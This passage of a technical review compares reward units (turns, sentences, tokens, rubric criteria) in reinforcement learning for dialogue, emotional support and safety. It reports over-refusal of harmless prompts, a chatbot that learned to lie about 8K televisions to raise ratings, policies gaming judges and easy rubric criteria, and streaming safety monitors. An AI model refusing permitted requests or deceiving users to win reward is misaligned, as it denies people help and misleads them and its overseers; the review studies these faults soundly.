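| Whole conversation | DMPO | 5.43 |
| Chosen run of turns | SDPO | 5.63 |

SDPO also came first, and single turns last among the trained versions, when the researchers repeated the comparison with a Mistral model.

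The whole-conversation methods, ETO and DMPO, differ from SDPO in their training data as well as their unit. DPO used the first differing turn in SDPO's own pairs, but ETO and DMPO used new conversations sampled from the beginning. These conversations scored higher than SDPO's replays, but training on them improved the policy less. Ma and colleagues suggest two reasons. A whole-conversation method also penalises the good turns in a bad conversation, and a new conversation may go better only because the partner behaved differently.

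Their analysis of run length starts each pair of runs at the turn where the two conversations diverge and varies only the length.

| Turns in each run | Goal score, talking to itself | Goal score, talking to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| 3 | 8.40 | 8.10 |
| 5 | 8.34 | 8.09 |
| Chosen by GPT-4o | 8.56 | 8.13 |
| All remaining turns | 8.19 | 7.97 |

Lengthening the run from one turn to three made a clear difference, but extending it to five made no further difference. Every chosen run has an odd number of turns, which suggests the count includes the partner's turns. A run of three would then contain only two replies by the agent, so the useful unit may be one exchange longer than a single turn.

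The advantage of letting GPT-4o choose the length is less convincing. It chose three turns for 89 per cent of the pairs, so the "chosen" version used nearly the same training data as the version fixed at three turns. Each figure comes from a single test, and a difference of 0.03 or 0.16 could be due to chance.

Using all remaining turns also gives the two runs different lengths, which causes trouble of its own. The derivation of the loss gives each turn an unknown constant, $\beta\ln Z$. With $T_w$ turns in the better run and $T_l$ in the worse one, the comparison contains

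$$(T_w-T_l)\,\beta\ln Z$$

and this disappears only if the runs are equally long. When Ma and colleagues paired three worse turns with one better turn, or five with three, the trained model could no longer hold a normal conversation. The lower score for all remaining turns may therefore reflect unequal lengths, and doesn't prove that the rest of a conversation is too large a unit.

Choosing a run also requires judging where the conversation went wrong. Three of the authors checked 40 of GPT-4o's choices. On average, they called 25 of the runs correct, 13.3 ambiguous and 1.7 incorrect. In the ambiguous cases, the choice seemed reasonable but they couldn't tell whether it was the best one. People would probably find the choices harder to judge if they also disagreed about what the conversation should achieve.

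Household tasks offer a contrast because a program can check whether the agent succeeded. In *HISR* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o groups turns that serve the same subgoal, such as opening a fridge and taking out a bowl. On one set of tasks, the average score was 78.4 with a reward for each turn and 80.6 with a reward for each group. Giving more weight to actions that looked important in hindsight raised these scores to 82.1 and 83.6. This weighting helped more than grouping the turns, both here and on a second set of household tasks. These subgoals have clear beginnings and ends, unlike a subgoal such as helping someone feel understood.

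### Rewarding progress in emotional support

*MICA* deals with emotional support. Its reward $r_t$ is the drop in distance to a supported state, calculated from three numbers that measure a simulated user's unmet needs to be understood, comforted and encouraged to act. An AI judge updates these numbers after each reply. A user's main need can change during the conversation. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of someone who first needs reassurance, later wants understanding, and eventually benefits from practical guidance.

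The immediate drop misses delayed effects, so *MICA* combines it with the discounted return $R_t$ from that turn onwards:

$$A_t=\frac12\cdot\frac{R_t-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}+\frac12\cdot\frac{r_t-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The first term compares the return with returns at the same turn number in other conversations from the same starting prompt. The second compares the immediate reward with rewards at every turn of those conversations. Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the corresponding means and standard deviations.

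Suppose the question about talking to her mother moves the daughter 0.5 further from the supported state, and the next two replies bring her 2.5 and 3 closer. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, the question's return is

$$-0.5+0.95\times 2.5+0.95^2\times 3\approx 4.6$$

If returns at that turn average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, the first comparison gives +1.6. If immediate rewards average 1 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the second gives −1. The question's credit is the average of the two, 0.3, so training mildly encourages a reply that immediate rewards alone would have discouraged.

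The researchers tested the method on EMPA, a benchmark of 30 simulated support conversations.

| Training | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9 | 53.5 | 13.3 | 15.7 |
| GRPO, one reward per conversation | 73.6 | 56.8 | 33.7 | 28.2 |
| REINFORCE++, one reward per conversation | 74.2 | 57.2 | 33.6 | 31.7 |
| REINFORCE++, a reward per turn | 78.3 | 62.8 | 36.9 | 50.3 |
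| *MICA* | 84.2 | 68.4 | 41.5 | 58.2 |

The two REINFORCE++ rows give the most direct comparison of turn rewards with whole-conversation rewards in emotional support. Both versions use the same judge's scores, and the conversation reward is the sum of the turn rewards. Turn rewards did better on all four models, by 3.3 to 18.6 points. The comparison isn't perfect, because the turn version credits each reply only with its immediate effect, while the conversation version credits every reply with the combined effect of all the replies.

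Adding credit for delayed effects raised scores further. On Qwen3-8B, the score was 38.5 with immediate credit alone, 36.1 with delayed credit alone and 41.5 with both. On Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding scores were 50.8, 54.5 and 58.2. The better single signal depended on the model, but using both scored highest on each model.

These gains were largely specific to long conversations in this simulated setting, which also provided the training environment. Qwen3-32B gained 15.3 points on EMPA but only 1.7 on each of two other tests of emotional intelligence.

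Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, also train on changes in a simulated user's state, but keep a separate reward for the final state. If $a$ is the intensity of the user's negative emotion and $q$ the quality of the relationship, both from 0 to 100, the turn reward is

$$r_t=\frac{-\Delta a_t+\Delta q_t}{200}$$

The final reward compares the outcome with a realistic success and a clear failure for that scenario. When a user presses the model to give up a necessary boundary, for example, success means a calmer user who may still be dissatisfied. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from −22.4 to +22.4, where 0 means the user ended up no better or worse than at the start. But both rewards measure the user's state, so neither directly checks whether the model kept the boundary. They depend on the simulated user not calming down just because the model gives in.

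### Immediate comfort and later benefit

Rewarding each turn separately favours replies that improve the score soonest. For example, telling the daughter that she is doing everything right would probably comfort her more quickly than asking about her mother. A discounted return reduces this bias, but it can only count effects that appear before the conversation ends.

Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, faced a similar conflict in sales conversations. Their agent received turn rewards for things like tone and not repeating itself, and a final reward for making a sale within the rules. A set of rewards that varies much more than the other can dominate training, so they normalised the two separately before combining them. This gave a simulated sales rate of 24.4 per cent, compared with 24.1 per cent when they added the rewards before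 normalising. The rate was 22.2 per cent before reinforcement learning and 21.6 per cent after training on single turns alone.

Giving more weight to delayed effects also changes how an assistant behaves. When *MICA* moved all the weight from immediate to delayed credit, the average conversation grew from about 27 turns to 32. *MICA* considers the longer conversations desirable because good support often takes time. Someone worried about users becoming dependent on a chatbot might prefer shorter ones, and we can't determine which view is right by measuring the distance to a supported state.

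Some harm appears only after the conversation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with chatbots that advised simulated customers on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, a customer's utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that lacked a required feature. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

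When a language model playing the customer rated the chatbot straight after the advice, training steadily raised satisfaction while utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none of them did. A false claim like this can raise a customer's expectations without changing what the television does. When the simulated customer gave the rating after learning how the purchase turned out, satisfaction and utility both rose.

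Sotopia-RL uses hindsight only up to the end of the conversation, so it would miss this kind of harm. Applying Liang and colleagues' method to the reply about the keys would require a model to simulate the following week, including how the mother reacts when she can't find the keys. The judge would then have more information, but would still have to weigh her distress against the lower risk of a crash.

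### Simulated users and AI judges

In nearly all of these experiments, language models play both the user and the judge. *MICA* uses Qwen3-235B in both roles during training, and EMPA uses Gemini 2.5 Pro in both. A policy could therefore score well by learning what language models write when they play a comforted person.

Replacing the judge during training changed the average EMPA scores by at most 2.7 points. Different judges also tended to move the user's three numbers in similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.78 to 0.88, where 1 means the same direction. This makes it less likely that the policy exploited the quirks of one judge, but all the judges were language models and could share a flaw, such as a bias toward praise.

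Rewarding turns separately gives the policy little to learn from if the judge scores nearly every reply the same, and one published conversation suggests this may be a problem. In it, a simulated user celebrates learning to parallel park, and the assistant congratulates her over twelve turns. The judge gives eleven of the twelve replies a score of 1 on each of the three needs. The other reply, which scores 1, 3 and 3, tells her that her driving licence is a medal she has earned.

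An improvement can also look smaller when humans rate it. GPT-4o scored Sotopia-RL's full method at 7.81 and the version trained only on goals at 7.21, a difference of 0.60. Human raters gave them 5.89 and 5.80, a difference of 0.09.

Results also depend on which model plays the other person. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the goals-only version scored higher than the starting model with GPT-4o as the partner (6.57 to 5.91) but lower with DeepSeek-V3 (5.57 to 6.00). Feng and colleagues found that SAVOIR's goal score was 17.8 per cent lower with Gemini 3 Pro as the partner than with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

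Simulated users are hard to check with another language model. GPT-4.1 rated Yang and colleagues' simulated customers at 4.897, slightly above the 4.885 it gave human experts. That may mean the simulation matches GPT-4.1's model of a customer better than people do.

Simulated users are also unusually patient. In EMPA, a conversation can last 45 turns, and the test stops early only if the user's state gets worse for five turns in a row. A real daughter might close the chat as soon as the assistant asked whether she had talked to her mother, before the question could lead to the benefit that justified it.

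## Refusals and safety judgements

In the third sentence of the reply about the keys, the assistant refuses to help the daughter get into her mother's email, then tells her that the insurer can explain what authority she needs. A safety judge could count this as refusing, helping or both, depending on how much text each label covers. The choice matters because training a model to avoid harm often makes it refuse harmless requests too, a fault called over-refusal.

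### One decision for the whole reply

According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), OpenAI trained its earlier models to make a single choice between complying and refusing. A written policy separated safe requests from unsafe ones, and the reward depended on whether the model made the choice the policy required. This encouraged the model to attend to how a request sounded. For example, OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details when asked in neutral terms how to ignite a compound used in fireworks, but refused outright when a request for the same details sounded malicious.

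A yes-or-no label is awkward for a reply that both refuses and helps. *Persistent Personas?* (2025), a study of role-playing chatbots, counts a reply as a refusal if it explicitly states that the model can't or won't do the task. By that rule, the whole reply about the keys is a refusal because it includes "I can't help you get into her email", even though two other sentences answer the daughter's other question. If developers penalised such refusals, the assistant could avoid the penalty by deleting that clause and keeping "The insurer can tell you what authority you need". The daughter would get the same help but wouldn't learn that the assistant had declined part of her request.

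In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team used whole-reply labels as rewards for a 4-billion-parameter model. A classifier labelled each reply safe, controversial or unsafe, and also recorded whether it was a refusal. One version of the reward was 1 if the classifier called the reply and any written reasoning safe, and 0 otherwise. The other version added a helpfulness score $h$ from a separate reward model:

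$$r=\begin{cases}\min(-10,h) & \text{if the reply or reasoning is unsafe}\\ \min(-5,h) & \text{if the reply is a refusal}\\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The table gives results for the model when it answers without reasoning first. WildGuard, a different classifier, judged both safety and refusals.

| Training | Safe replies | Refusals | Win rate on general requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
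| Safety reward only | 100.0% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Safety, refusal and helpfulness | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |

The test set contained 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. If the refusal rate covers all of them, the model trained on safety alone must have refused at least about 135 of the benign prompts. A second judge scored the model trained on the combined reward lower, rating 86.5 per cent of its replies safe, compared with 99.7 per cent for the safety-only model.

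Both versions scored whole replies, so the unit of scoring can't explain the difference between 96.6 and 5.3 per cent. A flat refusal is an easy way to earn a reward that measures only safety. The combined reward removes that incentive, but it still treats every refusal alike. If the classifier called the reply about the keys a refusal, that reply and "I can't help with that" would each earn −5, or less if its helpfulness score was lower.

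### Full refusal, partial refusal and compliance

To measure over-refusal, *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) introduced a finer division of replies into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as "What's the best way to gut a fish?", and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Full compliance is any direct attempt to answer, however inaccurate. Partial refusal mixes refusing with complying. Full refusal includes replies that only suggest alternatives to what the user asked for.

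Three of the authors labelled the replies, and each reply received two labels. The labels matched for 93.8 to 98.4 per cent of replies, depending on the model, with kappas of 0.89 to 0.97. These kappas are much higher than those for empathy, probably because the annotators had to decide only whether a model had declined, not whether it had declined well.

How researchers count partial refusals can change a model's apparent over-refusal considerably.

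| Model | Full refusals of safe prompts | Partial refusals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% | 59.6% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% | 29.6% |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 18.8% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 8.4% |

The first model fully refused 12 per cent of questions with figures of speech, such as how to kill time at an airport, and fully or partially refused 80 per cent. Of the later papers, *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) counts only full refusals, while *Refusal Tokens* (2024) gives partial refusals in brackets.

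By these definitions, the third sentence of the running reply is a full refusal, because it offers the daughter an alternative to getting into the email account. The whole reply is only a partial refusal, because it also answers her question about the keys. *XSTest* avoids this mismatch by asking one question per prompt. Its partial refusals also include muddled replies, such as one that calls killing time unsafe and then suggests ways to do it. A developer who rewarded partial refusals would therefore reward some confused replies along with deliberate partial help.

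Another rubric would give the third sentence a milder label. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) includes a five-point scale of refusal severity for an AI judge. A reply that refuses the exact request but offers a useful, safe alternative gets a 2, for a soft or partial refusal, while a clear refusal with little or no substitute gets a 3. The clause about the insurer therefore improves the label on this scale, though it makes no difference under *XSTest*.

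In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), 480 people evaluated 3,840 responses. Whatever the user's motive, they preferred partial compliance, which gives general information without details that someone could act on. The six reward models in the study tended to favour outright refusals, with or without an explanation, so training a policy with them would do little to encourage the replies that people preferred.

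### Labels for sentences and tokens

Some safety classifiers monitor a reply as the model writes it, so that software can stop it partway. These classifiers need labels for incomplete text. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) introduced the FineHarm dataset for this purpose, and the Qwen team built token labels automatically from replies already labelled unsafe or controversial.

The Qwen team's program cuts a reply after each token and has several language models continue from there. A classifier then labels the completed replies. If at least 85 per cent are unsafe or controversial, the token becomes a candidate for the point where the harm begins. The procedure resembles Math-Shepherd, with a safety classifier in place of the answer key. But it can flag harmless text. Many continuations of "To get into her email," might explain how to break into the account, but the next words could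 also be "you need her permission". A second model therefore checks only the text so far, and the token passes only if the model classifies that text as already unsafe. The program then finds the first token that passes both tests and gives it and every later token the label of the whole reply.

Annotators labelled sentences rather than tokens, because they tend to disagree about tokens. They marked the first sentence where a reply became unsafe or controversial, and the monitor's first warning fell inside that sentence in nearly 86 per cent of 813 replies. The Qwen team had already removed replies on which the annotators disagreed, so this figure excludes the cases where people found it hardest to mark that sentence.

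A monitor's labels normally trigger an interruption rather than a reward. In its comparisons, *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts a reply as unsafe if a monitor gives a warning at any point, which is like taking the minimum of the token scores. The Qwen team requires two flagged tokens in a row to reduce false alarms.

These labels would make poor rewards for a mixed reply. If the monitor flagged "Hiding the keys" as controversial, all the text after it would get the same label, including the refusal, the suggestion to ask the insurer and the advice to speak to a doctor. This does no harm if the software stops the reply there. But if the labels were used as rewards, training would discourage the later advice, and an assistant would get no credit for correcting its own mistake.

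*A2D* (2025) does train on token labels, in language models that can fill in text in any order. Developers hide some tokens in a harmful reply and train the model to replace them with an end-of-text marker, which teaches it to stop. If an assistant trained this way began to explain how to open the mother's account, it might break off without mentioning the insurer. Safety training can also concentrate on a reply's opening words. *SafeSteer* (2026) found this when it selected tokens from only the first position and got words such as "Sorry".

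### The safety of the whole output

For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues replaced refusal training with what they call safe-completions. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, limited high-level guidance, and a refusal that gives a reason and constructive alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores the final reply's safety $s$ against a written policy, and another scores its helpfulness $h$. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

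$$r=h\times s$$

A reply can help by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's underlying goal another way. The invented scores below show how the rule would treat three answers to the daughter's request about the email account.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for getting into the account | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
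| The third sentence of the reply | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Refusal training could treat the last two answers as equally correct. Safe-completion training encourages the assistant to explain itself and suggest the insurer, and nobody has to decide whether the sentence is a refusal. The reward still applies to the reply as a whole, so if the judge gave a safety score of 0.5 to the suggestion to hide the keys tonight, the reward for everything else would also halve.

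Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same model architecture, amount of safety training and other training data. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the models' replies to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87 per cent for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 per cent. Replies they considered clearly unsafe fell by a third.

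An AI grader reached similar conclusions on about 9,000 prompts. For malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that rise comes from the scale, which gives a hard refusal the lowest score by definition. The grader also scored helpfulness only on replies it had judged safe. The human reviewers did not use this scale, so their preference is better evidence that the partial help was useful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, including some harmless ones, the grader rated the two models equally safe, and helpfulness rose by about half a point.

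This is good evidence for rewarding safe help, but it doesn't compare different sizes of unit. The examples, the response options and the question put to the judge all changed, but the unit of reward was still the final reply. *ALTSTEER* (2026) has a related aim. It keeps the boundary between what a model will and won't do, but steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

### Safety rewards for separate steps

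Kim and Kumar come closest to testing whether the unit of reward affects over-refusal. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers. On harmful prompts, they rewarded the reasoning for exploring harmful possibilities, with that reward capped at 0.3, and rewarded the answer for being safe. The idea is that considering the dangerous reading of a request helps the model judge whether that reading is correct.

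They compared three ways of assigning credit. The score combines safety on harmful prompts with compliance on harmless prompts that look harmful, and a perfect score is 1.

| Reward | Tokens that receive it | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of the answer only | Reasoning and answer | 0.892 |
| Sum of the reasoning and answer rewards | Reasoning and answer | 0.910 |
| Separate reasoning and answer rewards | Each reward on its own part | 0.930 |

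The last two rows use the same two rewards, so the 0.020 gain is the best available estimate of what separate credit adds. But the version with separate credit also normalised the rewards separately and had its own rule for skipping replies during training. For each method, Kim and Kumar averaged the weights of four training runs into one model, so there is no measure of how much the scores vary between runs.

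The combined score also hides how much of the gain came from fewer refusals. With safety $d$ and compliance $c$, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d^2+c^2}{2}}$$

A model that scored 0.93 on both would get 0.93 overall, as would a perfectly safe model that complied with only about 85 per cent of the harmless prompts.

Separate rewards probably helped because the two parts had opposite jobs. With the summed reward, harmful reasoning kept increasing during training, and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. The refusal and the alternative in the assistant's third sentence also do different jobs, but both belong to the answer, so Kim and Kumar's method would give them the same reward. Their experiment can't show whether rewarding them separately would help.

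*STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared step-level and full-length preferences for safety. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote titled reasoning steps followed by an answer. The researchers explored many possible continuations and made preference pairs from either single steps or complete responses. They trained on each kind of pair with DPO, using the same number of examples.

| Measure | Complete responses | Single steps |
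|---|---|---|
| Safety score on disguised harmful requests | 0.6663 | 0.6955 |
| Refusals of unsafe *XSTest* prompts | 92.5% | 94.0% |
| Win rate on general instructions | 32.87% | 34.48% |

Steps did better on every measure, though by small margins. If Zhang and colleagues used all 200 unsafe prompts in *XSTest*, the difference in the second row is three prompts. The comparison doesn't measure refusals on safe prompts, so a model could score better in the second row by refusing more prompts of every kind. The higher win rate on general instructions makes that less likely.

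The paired steps also followed exactly the same earlier text, which makes them easier to compare. *SafeBranch* (2026), which trains agents that act in physical or simulated environments, suggests that this shared context matters. It also uses DPO, and compares training on preferences at a safety-critical step with training on preferences between whole sequences of actions. Training on whole sequences barely changed the agents, even when both sequences in a pair completed the task. But those sequences came from separate attempts, so their decisions arose in different situations. The failure could be due to the larger unit, the mismatched situations or both.

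Pairs of responses that begin the same way would suit the third sentence well. After "I can't help you get into her email without her permission", one version could stop and the other could mention the insurer. Preferring the second version would teach the assistant to offer an alternative without encouraging it to break into the account. *COMPASS* (2026) builds similar pairs for AI agents that search for information. Where the agent took an unsafe step, the preferred version gives constructive guidance or moves to something safe.

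*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) uses one reward for a model's reasoning about safety and another for whether its answer agrees with that reasoning. For harmless prompts, the model earns both rewards by concluding that the request isn't malicious and then answering it. Any fall in over-refusal could come from training on those prompts rather than from scoring the reasoning separately.

No study has isolated the effect of the unit on over-refusal, which also has causes unrelated to the unit. *Suan* (2026) finds that standard preference training often produces over-refusal, and reduces it by changing the training objective while keeping ordinary preference data. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models may reject harmless requests even after training on correct safety labels. The toxicity experiment by Wu and colleagues came closer to changing only the unit,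 but it measured toxic text, not refusals. A direct test would give the same judge the same replies, vary only which clauses, sentences or turns receive the rewards, and count refusals of harmless requests.

### Harm spread across several units

Even a single message can be harmful without containing a harmful phrase. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) uses two datasets in which annotators highlighted the toxic parts of online comments and posts. In one dataset, 6.1 per cent of toxic messages had no highlighted span, and in the other, 1.8 per cent had none. For *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), annotators marked either individual words or the entire sentence. Agreement was almost the same for spans (an alpha of 0.55) as for whole texts (0.56), but only three of the six annotators marked spans, and the measure for spans gave partial credit for overlap.

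Correcting only the highlighted part of a text may not remove the harm. *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (2026) compared people's preferences for local edits and whole-sentence rewrites. Local edits sometimes removed the offensive words but left a hurtful claim in place, while broader rewrites sometimes changed too much. Both the instructions and the highlighting differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of showing the model where the problem was.

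Harm can also build up over a conversation. Suppose the daughter asks in separate messages how to redirect her mother's post, how joint bank accounts work, and what to tell relatives who want to visit. Each answer could help a tired carer, but together they could help someone isolate a parent and take her money. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) describes an eating-disorder support chatbot that its operators suspended after users reported repeated advice about losing weight and restricting calories. The paper cites such reports as signs that harm may accumulate, not as proof of how it happens.

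Researchers sometimes withhold earlier turns of the conversation from the judge. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), an AI judge was given a description of the scenario and each user message with its reply, but no conversation history, so that earlier replies wouldn't influence its judgement of the current one. This helps to show whether a reply suited the message before it, but the judge can't detect when the same questionable advice is repeated across the conversation.

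*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) scored mental health conversations both turn by turn and as a whole, and found that average turn scores closely tracked whole-conversation scores. That makes turn scores useful for comparing chatbots, but two averages can match even if the judge misreads particular turns. The researchers acknowledge that their turn scores can't capture how earlier messages change the meaning of a reply.

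A judge who sees the daughter's whole conversation still has to decide which reply to penalise. Penalising all of them would teach the assistant to refuse ordinary questions from carers. A reward on the last turn could be more precise, because by then the assistant's context includes the earlier questions. The assistant could learn to ask what the mother wants before suggesting how to put off the relatives.

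The opposite error is to condemn a sentence that is acceptable in context. The Llama 2 model with its original system prompt made a similar mistake with users' questions, fully refusing 24 of the 25 *XSTest* prompts that placed violent or criminal words in a safe setting, such as a video game. In a conversation, "You could hide the keys tonight" would be alarming advice to a man who wanted to stop his wife from leaving the house, but reasonable people might disagree about it as advice to a daughter whose mother has dementia and still drives. A judge that sees only this sentence cannot tell which situation it refers to. Developers could fix this by showing the judge the daughter's message while still scoring only the one sentence.

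## Scoring by criteria instead of by stretches of text

Developers can also leave the reply whole and divide the judgement instead. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, often written for one particular message. A judge, usually a language model, checks each criterion against the whole reply or conversation, and a program combines the verdicts into one score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula:

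$$R=\text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the reply meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight, which is negative for a fault. The clip turns any total below 0 into 0 and any total above 1 into 1. A short rubric for the reply about the keys might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Does the reply meet it? |
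|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges that the situation is hard for the daughter | +1 | Yes |
| Declines to help with the email account without permission, and says what she can do instead | +2 | Yes |
| Warns that cancelling the insurance would not stop her mother driving | +3 | No |
| Suggests overriding the mother's decision before anyone has talked to her | −2 | Yes |

The reply scores $(1+2-2)/6\approx 0.17$. It omits the warning about insurance, which is worth half of the available credit, and no label on a sentence or clause could record that omission. Adding the warning would raise the score to 0.67.

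A criterion can also cover tone or emphasis. For example, "Gives the mother's decision as much weight as her safety" would distinguish between two replies that make the same claims with different emphasis. Because the developers set the list of criteria before scoring, the assistant can't earn extra points by splitting a sentence in two.

The size of a criterion still matters, as the size of a unit of text does. If the list also contained "Speaks warmly to the daughter", the words "This is hard to face" might earn credit twice, and sympathy would count for more than intended.

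Strengths can also make up for faults. With the warning added, the reply scores 0.67 even though it still suggests hiding the keys that night. A reply with neither the warning nor that suggestion would score 0.5. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes how a policy can learn to satisfy easy criteria in place of a critical one, and discusses grouping criteria so that a reply earns credit only by meeting the whole group. Changing a weight can reverse the order. If the penalty for overriding the mother were 4 points instead of 2, the reply with the warning would drop to 0.33, below the other reply's 0.5.

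Clipping negative totals to 0 can hide a fault completely. "Hide the keys tonight" would total −2 and "That's up to you" would total 0, but both would score 0.

### Who writes the list

Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a test of how language models handle health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it.

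*MoReBench* (2025) is closer to personal advice. For this benchmark, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 moral dilemmas, at least 20 for each. In 58.6 per cent of the dilemmas, the model advises a person, for example on whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. In the rest, the model has to decide how to act. The experts gave each criterion a weight from −3 to +3, and a second expert reviewed every rubric.

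A rubric of this kind doesn't have to favour one conclusion. For 30 of the dilemmas, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite choices, and the two sets had almost the same average score (0.53 and 0.55). A rubric for the daughter's question could reward a reply for considering her mother's independence, whether or not the reply recommended hiding the keys.

Somebody still has to decide which considerations belong on the list and how much weight each one gets. More than half of the *MoReBench* experts came from the United States, and all had a background in moral philosophy. A panel of people with early dementia might have given the last item in the example a weight of −4.

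Language models can write rubrics too. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a model a question and a reference answer and had it list 7 to 20 criteria, each marked as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. In one experiment, they trained separate policies on different kinds of rubric and tested them on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The policy scored 35.9 per cent when trained with AI rubrics written from reference answers, 34.8 per cent with human-written rubrics, and 32.0 per cent with AI rubrics written without reference answers. The last score is more relevant to personal advice, where reference answers are rare.

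*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) asked models to write their own rubrics for 100 of the *MoReBench* dilemmas. The best models included 89 per cent of the considerations in the human rubrics. This shows that they can name most of what the experts thought relevant, but not that they would weigh it the same way.

### Agreement on whether a reply meets a criterion

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. Each physician read a conversation and a reply, and decided whether the reply met one of 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. Nearly all cases had just two judgements, and 77 per cent of judgements were "met", so kappa was roughly

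$$\frac{0.775-(0.77^2+0.23^2)}{1-(0.77^2+0.23^2)}\approx 0.36$$

GPT-4.1, the benchmark's AI grader, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, two physicians agreed on 75.6 per cent of 911 items, with a kappa of 0.51.

Agreement was higher in *MoReBench*, where two experts checked three models' answers to 100 dilemmas against the rubrics with a kappa of 0.75. The authors had asked for objective criteria that each covered a single point. Two people can agree that an answer mentions a friend's feelings without agreeing on how much those feelings matter.

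Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of physicians disagreeing in HealthBench, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Physicians disagreed somewhat more about criteria with more evaluative wording, but the wording and length of the text together explained only about 1 per cent of the variation, so vague criteria don't seem to be the main cause of disagreement.

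If the same holds for advice, developers could reduce some disagreements by giving judges more information. For example, two judges who share the same values could disagree about the fourth criterion if one assumes that the mother has already refused to stop driving and the other assumes that nobody has asked her.

### Training on rubric scores

Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model and compared rubrics with simpler ways of scoring a whole reply. In the experiment on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the model scored 23.9 per cent when trained on a judge's plain rating from 1 to 10, 31.7 per cent when trained on ratings that compared each reply with a reference answer, and 35.9 per cent when trained with AI-written rubrics.

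The rubric judge in that experiment read the criteria and their importance, then gave a single overall rating. In the paper's main comparison, this worked better overall than adding up separate verdicts with fixed weights. Using the same general criteria for every question did worse than using criteria written for each question.

HealthBench scores replies with rubrics, so it may favour policies trained with rubrics, although rubric training also improved results on a multiple-choice science test. The experiment is evidence for telling the judge what to look for. Every version gave one reward to the whole reply, so the experiment does not show whether rewarding whole replies works better than rewarding sentences.

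For emotional support, *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* generates a new rubric for each turn. A model reads the conversation so far and writes specific criteria for understanding the user, comforting them and helping them move forward. It also weights these three aims for that turn. The researchers trained the model partly on 2,800 pairs of replies, each judged by a majority vote of three people, so it learned the majority's priorities.

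Replacing *MICA*'s reward with these rubrics raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on EMPA, the simulated support benchmark, from 28.1 to 81.2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, and from 25.4 to 36.7 with GPT-5.5 as the judge. The first gain may be exaggerated, because the 28.1 comes from the researchers' own reproduction of *MICA*, and the original paper reported 58.2 for the same starting model. Both methods score individual turns, so the comparison changes the kind of judgement but keeps the unit the same size.

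Sotopia-RL also combines several scores for each utterance. No experiment here compares criteria for a whole value-laden reply with separate labels for its sentences.

### Meeting the criteria without improving the reply

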